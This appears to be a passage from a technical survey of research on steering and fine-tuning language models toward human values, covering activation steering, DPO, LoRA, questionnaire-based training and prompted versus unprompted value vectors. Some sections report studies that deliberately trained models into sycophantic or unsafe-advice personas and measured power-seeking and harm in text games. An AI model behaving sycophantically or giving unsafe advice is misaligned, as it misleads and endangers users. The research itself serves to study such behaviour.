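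The overlap comes largely from the examples. A scenario labelled with both confidentiality and innovation contributes the same pair of responses to both vectors, and that pair contrasts generally good conduct with bad. Each value's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.99 with the overall direction from violating to complying. Writing separate scenarios for each value didn't solve the problem, because those pairs also contained the same contrast.

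These high cosines are compatible with the circle in *Steering Geometry*, because two vectors can point in almost the same direction before centring and in opposite directions after it. For example, (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 24 / 26 = 0.92. Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. CAA adds the vector without centring it, so it also adds the part that the vectors share.

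### Leaving one value out of the prompt

Mittal and colleagues address this with Value-Isolating Activation Steering (VIAS), which changes how they collect the pairs. For a scenario that involves privacy, integrity and innovation, the model answers once with a prompt listing all three values and once with a prompt that leaves out innovation. An LLM judge then checks that the first answer complies with innovation, the second doesn't, and both comply with at least half of the other values. Both answers are now mostly well behaved, so subtracting their activations should cancel much of the general direction and leave the direction for innovation.

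Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 passed the checks for Qwen, 803 for Mistral and 753 for Phi. These pairs were spread unevenly over the 21 values.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of cosine, original pairs | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Average size of cosine, VIAS pairs | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Effective number of directions, VIAS pairs | 16.5 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
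| Effect on target value relative to other values | −0.53 | −0.14 | 0.45 |

The overlap fell sharply, but the last row shows that the vectors still didn't control each value separately. Mittal and colleagues calculated that row by steering toward each value on 16 scenarios and dividing the change in compliance with that value by the average size of the change in compliance with the others. A well-isolated vector would score far above 1. On Qwen and Mistral, steering toward a value lowered compliance with it on average. On Phi, compliance with the target value rose, but by less than half the average size of the change in the others.

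Phi had the most overlap and the best control, the opposite of what the method was meant to achieve. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but noise could explain the low cosines. Two random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so poorly estimated vectors will show little overlap. Qwen had only 18 pairs per value on average. Mittal and colleagues also point out that omitting a value from the prompt may change how the model treats the remaining values.

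### Steering several values at once

The simplest way to steer toward several values is to add their vectors, weighted by importance. This works badly when the vectors point in similar directions. Suppose one customer cares three times as much about privacy as about innovation, and another has the opposite priorities. If the two value vectors are equally long and perpendicular, the customers' combined vectors have a cosine of 0.6. That rises to 0.98 when the value vectors themselves have a cosine of 0.93, so the two customers get almost the same steering.

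Opposing values cause a different problem. If the vectors for tradition and self-direction pointed in opposite directions, equal pushes toward both would largely cancel. Mittal and colleagues describe earlier attempts to avoid such interference by adding each vector at a different layer, adjusting the strengths as the model writes, or training the vectors to be perpendicular.

The main version of VIAS combines values by averaging the differences from all the retained pairs into one vector, which it uses for every scenario, whichever values the scenario involves. The paper compares this with a values prompt, which lists the relevant values and asks the model to follow them, and with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights on the model's own responses that the judge had found fully compliant. The table shows the percentage of 800 test scenarios in which a response complied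 with every relevant value.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Values prompt | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 63.8 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| Steering with original pairs | 60.4 | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Steering with VIAS | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Original pairs plus values prompt | 67.0 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| VIAS plus values prompt | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

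VIAS with a prompt beat the prompt alone on all three models, but only Phi's 12-point gain was statistically significant. The gains on Qwen and Mistral were 2.3 and 3.1 points (*p* = 0.108 and 0.054). They may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried a range of steering strengths and reported the highest scores, whereas a prompt has no strength to adjust.

On Phi, the prompt alone made results slightly worse. It also lowered the share of individual values that responses satisfied, from 87.9% to 85.9%. In one example, the prompted model listed five of the six requested values but ignored the sixth, flexibility, which it had satisfied without the prompt. VIAS gave Phi a large gain, but steering at a later layer didn't help. Mittal and colleagues don't know why Phi benefited most.

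Fine-tuning with this recipe had little effect. Compared with base models run under the same settings, the changes were +2.0, −1.9 and +3.0 points, and only Phi's was clearly different from zero. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning together with the values prompt, so the table doesn't show whether that combination could have matched VIAS.

These gains don't show that VIAS can steer individual values. A targeted version, which used only the vectors for the values in each scenario and weighted them by reliability, scored 60.2%, 65.9% and 61.6% without a prompt, no better than the single vector on any model. The better examples may simply have produced a better general vector. The original pairs were poor at producing even a general vector. Reversing the vectors from those pairs should have made the models misbehave, but only Mistral's compliance fell.

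The values that responses missed also help explain the gains. At baseline, models complied with integrity and respect in over 92% of relevant scenarios, but with innovation in only 33–39%. VIAS most often recovered innovation. In one scenario, an employee asks how to access customer data without detection. With the values prompt, Mistral refused and pointed to the proper channels. With VIAS added, it also suggested improving the workflow, and the judge credited it for innovation.

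That suggestion is useful, but another recovered answer mainly told a manager that innovation was important and had to be balanced with compliance. Giving credit for that comes close to rewarding a model for naming a value. The researchers chose these examples by hand. VIAS also lost values that the prompt had satisfied. On Qwen, it turned 77 failures into successes and 59 successes into failures.

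Two people checked the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, by labelling 248 combinations of response and value. The judge's labels matched theirs in 80.6% and 81.5% of cases, while the two people's labels matched each other in 76.6%. Much of this agreement could be chance, because about 80% of the labels were "complies". Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.40 and 0.43 between the judge and each person, and 0.25 between the two people. A second judge, from the Mistral family, gave baseline scores 16 to 17 points lower, but the main comparisons kept the same direction, including the non-significant gains on Qwen and Mistral. The table is therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for estimating how often a model follows the code of conduct.

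## How is a value trained into a model's weights?

To train tradition into a model, a developer gathers answers that favour it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model tends to write similar answers.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Each example consists of a prompt *x* and a desired answer *y*, which a person or another model can write, sometimes by following a written constitution for the model's character. Training lowers the loss

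*L* = −Σ ln π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to token *y*ₜ after reading the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose an example answer to the holiday question begins "You should stay", and the model gives "stay" a probability of 10% at that point. The token then adds −ln 0.1 = 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 50%, it adds only 0.7.

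The loss weights every token equally, so the model learns the style of the examples along with the value. If most of the answers favouring tradition open with a sentence about grandparents, the model will learn to open that way too. SFT also includes no examples of answers to avoid.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Developers previously used such pairs to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can optimise for the same objective with a single loss, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this with making training simpler and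 more stable.

For one pair, the loss is

*L* = −ln σ( β ln [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β ln [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The prompt, such as the holiday question |
| *y*₊ | The preferred answer, which advises staying because of the family custom |
| *y*₋ | The rejected answer, which advises going because of the promotion |
| π(*y* \| *x*) | The probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer |
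| π₀(*y* \| *x*) | The probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training |
| β | A positive number; higher values keep the model closer to the reference |
| σ | The sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |

Training minimises the average loss over all the pairs. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = 0.69. If β = 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the expression in brackets becomes 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln ½) = 0.69, so σ gives 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

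Each pair therefore pushes the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The push is stronger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. In the example, its relative size is 0.5 at the start and 0.33 after the improvement. It would have been 0.67 if the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

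The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, the loss is again 0.41, although the model is now less likely to write either. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has compared.

Only what the two answers in a pair share cancels out, as with the pairs used for activation steering. If the preferred answers are also longer and warmer, the model learns to write longer, warmer answers as well as to express tradition.

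### LoRA adapters

Training with either loss can change every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) instead froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them, called an adapter. If a layer multiplies its input by a *d* × *k* weight matrix *W*, LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a *d* × *r* matrix, *A* is an *r* × *k* matrix, and the rank *r* is small.

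For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Subtracting *BA* later restores the original model exactly.

Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy with 100 adapters would take up 354 gigabytes. A developer could therefore keep an adapter for each of Schwartz's values and load whichever one a user needs.

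### Training on questionnaire answers

A value questionnaire is appealing as training data because it is short and psychologists have worked out what it should cover. In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's questionnaire answers also changes its behaviour elsewhere. They have since revised the study and retitled it *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*.

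Researchers wrote 594 short statements covering the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, plus objectivity. Three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B) rated each statement from 1 to 6 under many wordings of the question, and the most common rating became the baseline. To lower a value, the researchers replaced its ratings with a low number such as 1 and kept the baseline ratings for the other 19. They then trained the model on these ratings using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. Combining statements and wordings gave 16,000 examples, each with a single-digit answer.

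The comparison model went through the same training with its own unaltered ratings, so any difference between the two models must come from the changed ratings rather than from practice at filling in questionnaires.

The first behavioural test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o picked the value most relevant to each post, then judged what verdict someone would give if they cared a lot about that value and what verdict they would give if they cared little. In one post, the writer had recently got out of debt and refused to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who cares about personal security would probably side with the writer, so lowering that value should make a model more critical of the writer.

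The researchers measured the probabilities of three verdicts (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral) and scored how far they moved in the expected direction. Probability that moves directly between "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong" counts twice, because one verdict loses it and the other gains it, so a score of 20 can mean that only 10 percentage points moved.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
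|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the lowered value's rating on new statements | 2.03 | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Average change in the other values' ratings | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Shift in Reddit verdicts after lowering a value, first version | 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| The same, revised version | 10.5 | 18.3 | 5.0 |
| Shift in Reddit verdicts after raising a value, revised version | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Positive shifts are in the expected direction. The revised version groups the values into Schwartz's original ten and scores neutral verdicts differently, so the two versions aren't directly comparable.

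The training clearly changed the questionnaire answers and mostly didn't affect the other values. The verdicts moved less. As the last row shows, raising a value had a much smaller effect than lowering one, which matters most to anyone who wants a model to express a value more strongly. On Qwen3 8B, lowering security gave a score of 61, while raising it moved the verdicts 2.5 points in the wrong direction. One likely reason is that the models already rated many of these values highly, so training had little room to raise them.

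A large change on the questionnaire also didn't guarantee a large change in the verdicts. In the first version, Falcon3 7B's rating for personal security dropped by 2.23 points, but its verdicts moved 6.4 points in the wrong direction. Qwen3 8B's rating dropped by only 1.32 points, and its verdicts moved 34.4 points in the right direction.

In the revised version, conformity training shifted all three models 2 to 4 points in the wrong direction over 500 posts. Nie and colleagues blame the training statements for interpersonal conformity, which were mostly about politeness, such as saying please or smiling at strangers. GPT-4o had applied the same label to posts about boundaries and difficult friendships. Dependability transferred better, and its training statements about keeping promises were close to the situations in the posts. Training to lower tradition also had the opposite effect, but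 with only 31 posts, this could easily be noise.

In the revised version, the researchers also tried DPO and two forms of activation steering. The average shifts ranged from −3.5 to 1.2, far below those for SFT. However, they used only one recipe for each method, and the test doesn't require the model to write anything. It measures the probability of a one-word verdict, which may favour a model trained on one-digit answers.

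### Text adventures

A second test had the models play MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games in which a player pursues goals and can lie, steal or hurt other characters. This time, Nie and colleagues changed several ratings at once. For example, a profile meant to reduce power-seeking set both power values to 1 and raised concern for others. On each measure, a player who chooses at random scores 100.

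On Qwen3 8B, this profile cut power-seeking from 128 to 102 and harm to other characters from 194 to 102. The game score stayed at about 120, so the model hadn't started playing at random. But the whole drop in power-seeking came from one of the benchmark's four components, while the other three (physical, social and financial power) each rose slightly. The total for moral violations didn't change.

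The results for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to read as a change in values. A profile with high power and low conformity, meant to win more points, raised moral violations from 89 to 99 but lowered the game score from 114 to 107. Nie and colleagues conclude that the training worked but that they had guessed wrong about which values win games. However, those scores moved toward 100, which would also happen if training had made the model's choices more random. Even the profile designed to reduce violations raised them slightly. Falcon3 7B hardly changed under any profile.

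### How far does trained behaviour spread?

Going from rating statements to judging a quarrel changes the task. Trained behaviour seems to spread in a more regular way when only the topic changes. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that showed one of two undesirable personas, or consistent patterns of behaviour: giving unsafe advice and being sycophantic. The training answers covered a single topic, such as medicine, and the researchers then asked the models about other topics, such as home repairs. An LLM judge decided whether each answer showed the persona.

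They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, which produced models with anything from weak to strong versions of each persona. For each pair of topics, the rates of bad answers followed a formula:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ *a* + *b* × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope *b* shows how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For example, if *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice rose to 84%, its rate of unsafe repair advice would rise to 54%.

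The researchers then fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. For sycophancy, the predictions explained 94% of the variation in the typical case. For unsafe advice they explained 67%, and some models departed from the pattern. OLMo-3-7B, for example, had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

How far the behaviour spread also depended on the persona. Sycophancy was almost as common on new topics as on the training topic. Unsafe advice spread less, and training only the last three layers limited it further. Using LoRA or penalising large weights barely changed the slope, so a small adapter doesn't imply a narrow change in behaviour.

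How much spread is desirable depends on the purpose. Someone who wants advice that respects tradition wants it on every topic, while a bank may want its assistant to conform strictly to rules only when discussing accounts. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't train any Schwartz values, so we don't know whether tradition would spread like sycophancy or like unsafe advice. All their topics were also requests for advice. Nie and colleagues' erratic results suggest that a line fitted on one task may not predict results on another.

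Training a model on opinions about one topic can also change its answers on others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to match how Americans had answered multiple-choice opinion surveys. If 54% of respondents had chosen A and 34% had chosen B, the model learned to give those probabilities to the two letters. Training on any one of eight topics brought its answers on nearly all the others closer to the public's. One of the largest gains was on trust in institutions after training on politics.

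Some of that spread may have little to do with opinions. Jo found that adjusting the model's temperature, which didn't change how it ranked the options, reduced the average mismatch from 0.22 to 0.17. Training reduced it to 0.13 on new questions. An overconfident model could therefore improve on every topic just by becoming less confident.

### When survey training damages knowledge

The same training made Jo's model worse at MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell and uncertainty rose on almost all of the 15 subjects Jo plotted. Jo suspects the cause is the multiple-choice format that the training shares with MMLU. The model may have learned new habits for choosing among the letters A, B, C and D, then applied them to MMLU, where only one letter is correct for each question.

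Training must have changed which letter the model ranked first, because Jo scored only the most likely letter and accuracy still fell. Greater uncertainty alone can't explain the drop, since spreading probability more evenly leaves the most likely letter the same. The result comes from a single small model in a workshop paper, and larger models may be less affected. But the risk applies to any value training that uses a fixed answer format, including one-digit ratings.

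### The practical burden

Fine-tuning data can be made from a small set of sentences. Nie and colleagues made 16,000 examples from 594, though the failure with conformity may have happened because the sentences covered that value too narrowly. Training took about three hours per value on one data-centre chip, or 60 hours for all 20 values. By comparison, a ConVA steering vector takes under 20 minutes, and a prompt needs no training.

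Training and serving quickly become harder when people want different mixtures of values. Nie and colleagues could put several altered ratings into one training run, but each new profile needed its own run. At three hours each, training adapters for the 959 people in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's data would take about 120 days on a single chip. Hu and colleagues point out that merging an adapter into the weights for speed makes it hard for a server to process requests for different adapters together.

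A bad adapter is quick to remove but slow to correct. If a developer finds that a tradition adapter has made a model disapprove of divorce, she has to work out which training examples caused this, replace them, train again and repeat the tests. xAI, by comparison, could correct Grok's system prompt by deleting a sentence.

Jo also has to know what to test, since nobody can find a side effect by looking at millions of trained numbers. She trained another copy of the small model on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most popular replies to everyday questions. Its MMLU scores went up, but its jokes consistently stopped before the punchline, and about a third of its short stories broke off early. Jo noticed because two of the eight free-text test questions happened to ask for a joke and a story.

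## Do prompted and unprompted values use the same internal mechanism?

A model might advise someone to stay for the family holiday because its training inclined it to, or because its system prompt includes an instruction to value tradition. The advice could be identical even if the internal mechanisms differed. This difference matters to anyone making a steering vector. ConVA derives its vectors from texts written without a value prompt, while the persona-vector pipeline uses prompted answers. Han and colleagues note that researchers mostly choose between the two sources by intuition.

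*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares prompted and unprompted values directly, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It concludes that they share part of their mechanism and that each also has a part of its own.

### Two vectors for each value

The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages relevant to Schwartz's ten original values from real users' conversations with chatbots. The model answered them with an empty system prompt and again with an instruction in the system prompt to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed the value.

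Within each condition, the researchers subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, as CAA does, to get an unprompted and a prompted vector for each value at every layer. They also tried finding the vectors with a linear classifier, as ConVA does, but those vectors steered less well. The classifier's unprompted vectors raised questionnaire scores by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for subtraction.

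Both sets of answers in the prompted subtraction were generated with the value prompt, so anything the prompt changes in every answer cancels out. The subtraction leaves the difference between answers where the prompt took effect and answers where it didn't. In this condition, the model obeys the system prompt by expressing tradition, so the subtraction can't separate obeying the prompt from expressing the value.

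The unprompted vector has a different weakness, because without a prompt, whether an answer expresses a value probably depends a lot on the question. In one printed example for achievement, the answer that expresses the value is about getting a higher salary, and the one that doesn't is about how to stop measuring one's worth by productivity. ConVA's matched pairs were meant to avoid such differences in topic, but the unprompted vector includes any topic that usually goes with the value.

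### Removing the overlap

To find out what each vector contains that the other doesn't, the researchers subtracted the part that points in the other's direction. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the unprompted vector is *u* = (2, 1) and the prompted vector is *p* = (4, 0). The part of *u* that points along *p* is

[(*u* · *p*) / (*p* · *p*)] *p* = (8 / 16) × (4, 0) = (2, 0),

so the unprompted remainder is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). In the other direction, the part of *p* that points along *u* is (8 / 5) × (2, 1) = (3.2, 1.6), and the prompted remainder is (0.8, −1.6).

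Each remainder is perpendicular to the vector whose direction was removed. If a remainder still steers the model toward tradition, its original vector had an effect that the other vector can't account for. This procedure always shrinks both vectors by the same fraction, and in the example each remainder is 45% as long as its original.

For other tests, Han and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find the single axis that best fits both vectors, which they call the shared axis. A second axis, perpendicular to it, captures the contrast between the vectors. One end represents what is distinctive about unprompted expression, and the other what is distinctive about prompted expression.

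| In the two-number example | Direction |
|---|---|
| Shared axis | (0.99, 0.10) |
| Distinct to unprompted expression | (−0.10, 0.99) |
| Distinct to prompted expression | (0.10, −0.99) |

The shared axis here is closer to the prompted vector (6 degrees away) than to the unprompted one (21 degrees away), because the prompted vector is longer and so has more influence on the fit.

The researchers also used the axes to sort the model's neurons. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and each has a fixed output vector, which it multiplies by its current activation and adds to the residual stream. For each value, the researchers kept the 15% of neurons whose output vectors lay most strongly in the plane of the two value vectors. They then assigned a neuron to one of the three directions if the neuron pointed within 30 degrees of that direction.

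The three groups cover equal angles, so neurons pointing in random directions would fall into them equally often. Instead, shared neurons outnumbered each of the other two groups, even when the researchers changed both cut-offs. This is good evidence that the overlap is more than an accident of averaging.

### Steering with the vectors and their remainders

The table shows how much each vector changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores, averaged over the ten values. The questionnaire is the PVQ. For the free-text version, GPT-4o scored the model's written answers from 0 to 10.

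| Vector added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free text, English | Free text, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted remainder | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 | +0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 | +0.52 |

Without the overlap between the two vectors, the unprompted vector loses almost all of its effect on the English questionnaire, while the prompted vector keeps more than half. Han and colleagues infer that the prompted vector contains extra information that makes it steer more strongly.

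The free-text results don't show this difference. The two full vectors score almost the same, and so do the two remainders. The effects are also smaller, since the free-text gain of 1.03 is about 10% of its scale, while the questionnaire gain of 1.86 is 37% of its scale. Whatever extra the prompted vector contains seems to matter mostly when the model rates how similar it is to a portrait.

This may be because some of the system prompts resemble a questionnaire. One template describes a person who scores 6 on the value, on a scale from 1 to 6. Another asks whether the model prioritises the value and supplies the answer "Strongly agree". A vector taken from answers to such prompts could include a tendency to claim the value as well as a tendency to favour it.

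Vector length could also explain part of the gap. The researchers multiplied every vector by the same strength, 4, so longer vectors shifted the model's activations further. In Llama 3.1 8B, the full prompted vector raised the English questionnaire score by 1.73 at strength 2, while its remainder raised it by 1.10. At strength 4, the remainder raised the score more, by 1.75 compared with 1.02 for the full vector. Strength 4 was probably too high for the full vector. A comparison at one strength can't show whether a vector does better because of its direction or its size.

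The researchers extracted the vectors from English answers, then tested them on Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean versions of the questionnaire. Both full vectors raised Qwen's scores in all four languages, by 1.29 to 2.71 points, so the vectors can't consist only of English vocabulary. In Korean, the prompted remainder raised the score by about as much as the full prompted vector (+1.96 and +1.95), while the unprompted remainder lowered it by 0.58.

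The transfer was much less reliable in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. At strength 2, the two full vectors raised its English scores by 0.80 and 0.65 but lowered its Korean scores by about 1.6. Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, behaved more like the 7-billion-parameter one. The prompted vector gave the larger average gain in all four, by between 0.08 points (Qwen3-14B) and 0.91 points (Gemma 2 9B).

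Both kinds of vector also affected choices in MACHIAVELLI, the set of text adventures that Nie and colleagues used. The prompted vector for power increased power-seeking by 11.3%, and the unprompted one by 6.6%. Each benevolence vector reduced power-seeking by about 3%. The unprompted benevolence vector cut moral violations by 9.8%, compared with 7.5% for the prompted one, so prompted vectors don't always have the larger effect.

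### The shared part

If the shared neurons help the model express values, amplifying them should raise its scores. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers multiplied the activations of each group of neurons by 7. Averaged over five languages, questionnaire scores rose by 1.44 points for the shared neurons, 0.86 for the prompted ones and 0.39 for the unprompted ones. The order was the same on Llama 3.1 8B with a smaller multiplier, but the differences between groups were slight (0.72, 0.64 and 0.47). On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, amplifying any of the groups lowered the average score.

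The shared axes also reflect Schwartz's four broad groups of values. Han and colleagues rotated and scaled the ten axes to fit the theoretical circle, then measured the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Steering Geometry* instead tested similarity using every pair of vectors.

| Model | Four groups: shared axes | Four groups: random directions | Ten values: shared axes | Ten values: random directions |
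|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Random directions score 0.53 to 0.56 for the four groups because it is easy to rotate and stretch four points until they roughly fit a pattern, so the models' scores should be compared with that range rather than with 0. Qwen2.5-7B scores clearly higher, but the uncertainty ranges overlap for the other two models. With ten values, only Qwen2.5-7B scores noticeably higher than random directions, although all three models score higher than they do when the value labels are shuffled. The axes that contrast prompted and unprompted expression didn't form a circle, which supports the view that the meaning of the values lies mainly in the shared part.

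The individual neurons are harder to interpret. The researchers found the text excerpts that activated each neuron most and had GPT-4o-mini describe what the excerpts had in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, one shared neuron for tradition responded to spiritual and religious practices across cultures, and one for universalism responded to the unity of human experience. But only 5–9% of the selected neurons had descriptions with an identifiable connection to values. One of the top shared neurons for achievement in Llama 3.1 8B responded to Scorpion, a character in the *Mortal Kombat* video games.

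### Why unprompted values produce more varied wording

Han and colleagues steered the model on 2,973 invented dilemmas and measured how varied its answers were. One measure, Distinct-2, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. "Keep the custom and keep the peace" has six two-word sequences, but "keep the" occurs twice, so its score is 5/6 = 0.83. Longer texts contain more repetition, so the researchers also calculated a version that corrects for length.

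| Vector added | Distinct-2 | Corrected for length | Frequent words when steering toward achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 0.362 | 0.298 | work, project, high |
| Prompted | 0.342 | 0.298 | achievement, growth, goals |
| Unprompted remainder | 0.402 | 0.345 | provide, consider, term |
| Prompted remainder | 0.203 | 0.182 | achieve, excellence, goal |

The difference between the two full vectors is small and disappears after correcting for length. The remainders differ much more. However, "provide", "consider" and "term" are not specifically related to achievement, and the unprompted remainder had little effect on the questionnaire. Answers produced with this remainder may be more varied partly because it makes the model talk less about the value.

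Other evidence also suggests that a value prompt narrows wording. When the model answered without steering, Distinct-2 was 0.439 without a value prompt and 0.418 with one, and the answers were almost equally long. The gap between the two vectors was also larger in most of the other models. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the scores were 0.271 for unprompted vectors and 0.169 for prompted ones.

To see which words a vector favours, the researchers converted it into token probabilities, as the model does with its final activation. The prompted vectors favoured words related to their value, such as "success" for achievement and "safety" for security. The researchers then measured how evenly each vector spread probability across all tokens, from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (equal for every token). The average was 0.313 for unprompted vectors and 0.141 for prompted ones.

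Removing the overlap made this concentration stronger. Only about 2% of the top words for the unprompted remainders weren't English, compared with about a fifth for the prompted ones. Many of the prompted remainders' non-English words were Chinese or Russian words for the same value, which fits the prompted remainder's strong result in Korean.

For tradition, the prompted remainder favoured "traditions", "honoring" and "continuity". The unprompted remainder favoured "famous", "tourist", "romantic" and "picturesque", which sound like travel writing. People who ask chatbots about traditions may often be planning trips, and the unprompted vector seems to reflect that topic. What looks like a broader way of expressing a value could therefore partly be vocabulary from the situations where that value comes up.

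A prompt that names achievement might make the model's wording less varied simply because the model repeats words from the prompt. Han and colleagues tested this with prompts that described behaviours, such as seeking out difficult tasks and setting demanding goals, without naming the value.

| Source of the vector | Distinct-2 | Corrected for length | Evenness over the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
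| No value prompt | 0.346 | 0.422 | 0.313 |
| Prompt that names the value | 0.280 | 0.322 | 0.141 |
| Prompt that only describes behaviour | 0.348 | 0.400 | 0.159 |

The researchers call the recovery slight and conclude that narrowing is a basic property of prompting. The last column supports this reading, but the answers don't, because leaving out the value's name closed the whole gap in Distinct-2 and about four-fifths of it after correcting for length. Someone who wants more natural answers could therefore start by describing the value in the prompt instead of naming it.

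### The prompted part and instructions in general

Prompting appears to do more than activate the chosen value, because the difference between prompted and unprompted vectors points in a similar direction across values. Han and colleagues subtracted each unprompted vector from its prompted counterpart. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, where unrelated directions would average close to 0, and a single direction accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the variation among them.

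The researchers think this common direction reflects a general tendency to comply with the system prompt. The way they built the vectors makes this plausible, because in the prompted condition every answer that counted as expressing the value also did what the prompt asked. To test this, they steered models along the common direction in two tasks unrelated to values. In one, the model had to translate a sentence into Spanish or French and follow an instruction about a person's gender. In the other, it had to follow simple rules, such as including a keyword or keeping to a set length.

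| Task | Model | No steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Gender instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 45% | 52% |
| Simple rules | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| Simple rules | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Simple rules | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.6% |

The translation results support a modest general effect. On the simple rules, though, steering helped one model slightly and cut the success rate of the other two by about half. Han and colleagues explain that the direction makes a model more willing to do what it can already do but doesn't give it new skills. That could explain why a model doesn't improve, but not why it gets worse. Strong steering often damages the text, which may explain the drop.

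More compliance isn't always desirable, because the same effect can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Default values, trained values and prompts

Nearly all the vectors come from instruction-tuned models, so an unprompted answer that favours benevolence may reflect that tuning, the model's earlier training on text, or both. The study can't separate these sources.

Han and colleagues also didn't fine-tune any model toward a value. Their plain-language summary describes training and prompting as "not simple substitutes", but they compared prompting with the tendencies that existing models already had. An adapter trained on answers favouring tradition might strengthen the unprompted mechanism, or it might make the model behave as if a prompt for tradition were always present. Extracting the same vectors before and after fine-tuning would help show which happens.

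All the vectors depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of which answers express a value. These seem fairly reliable, since they matched those of three human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300 items, with averages from 85% for self-direction to 98% for universalism. The researchers also told GPT-4o-mini to look for intentions and actions, not phrases. But if a value's vocabulary still influenced its judgments, the effect would be larger in the prompted condition, where the system prompt supplies that vocabulary. This could explain part of the prompted vectors' bias toward words like "success".

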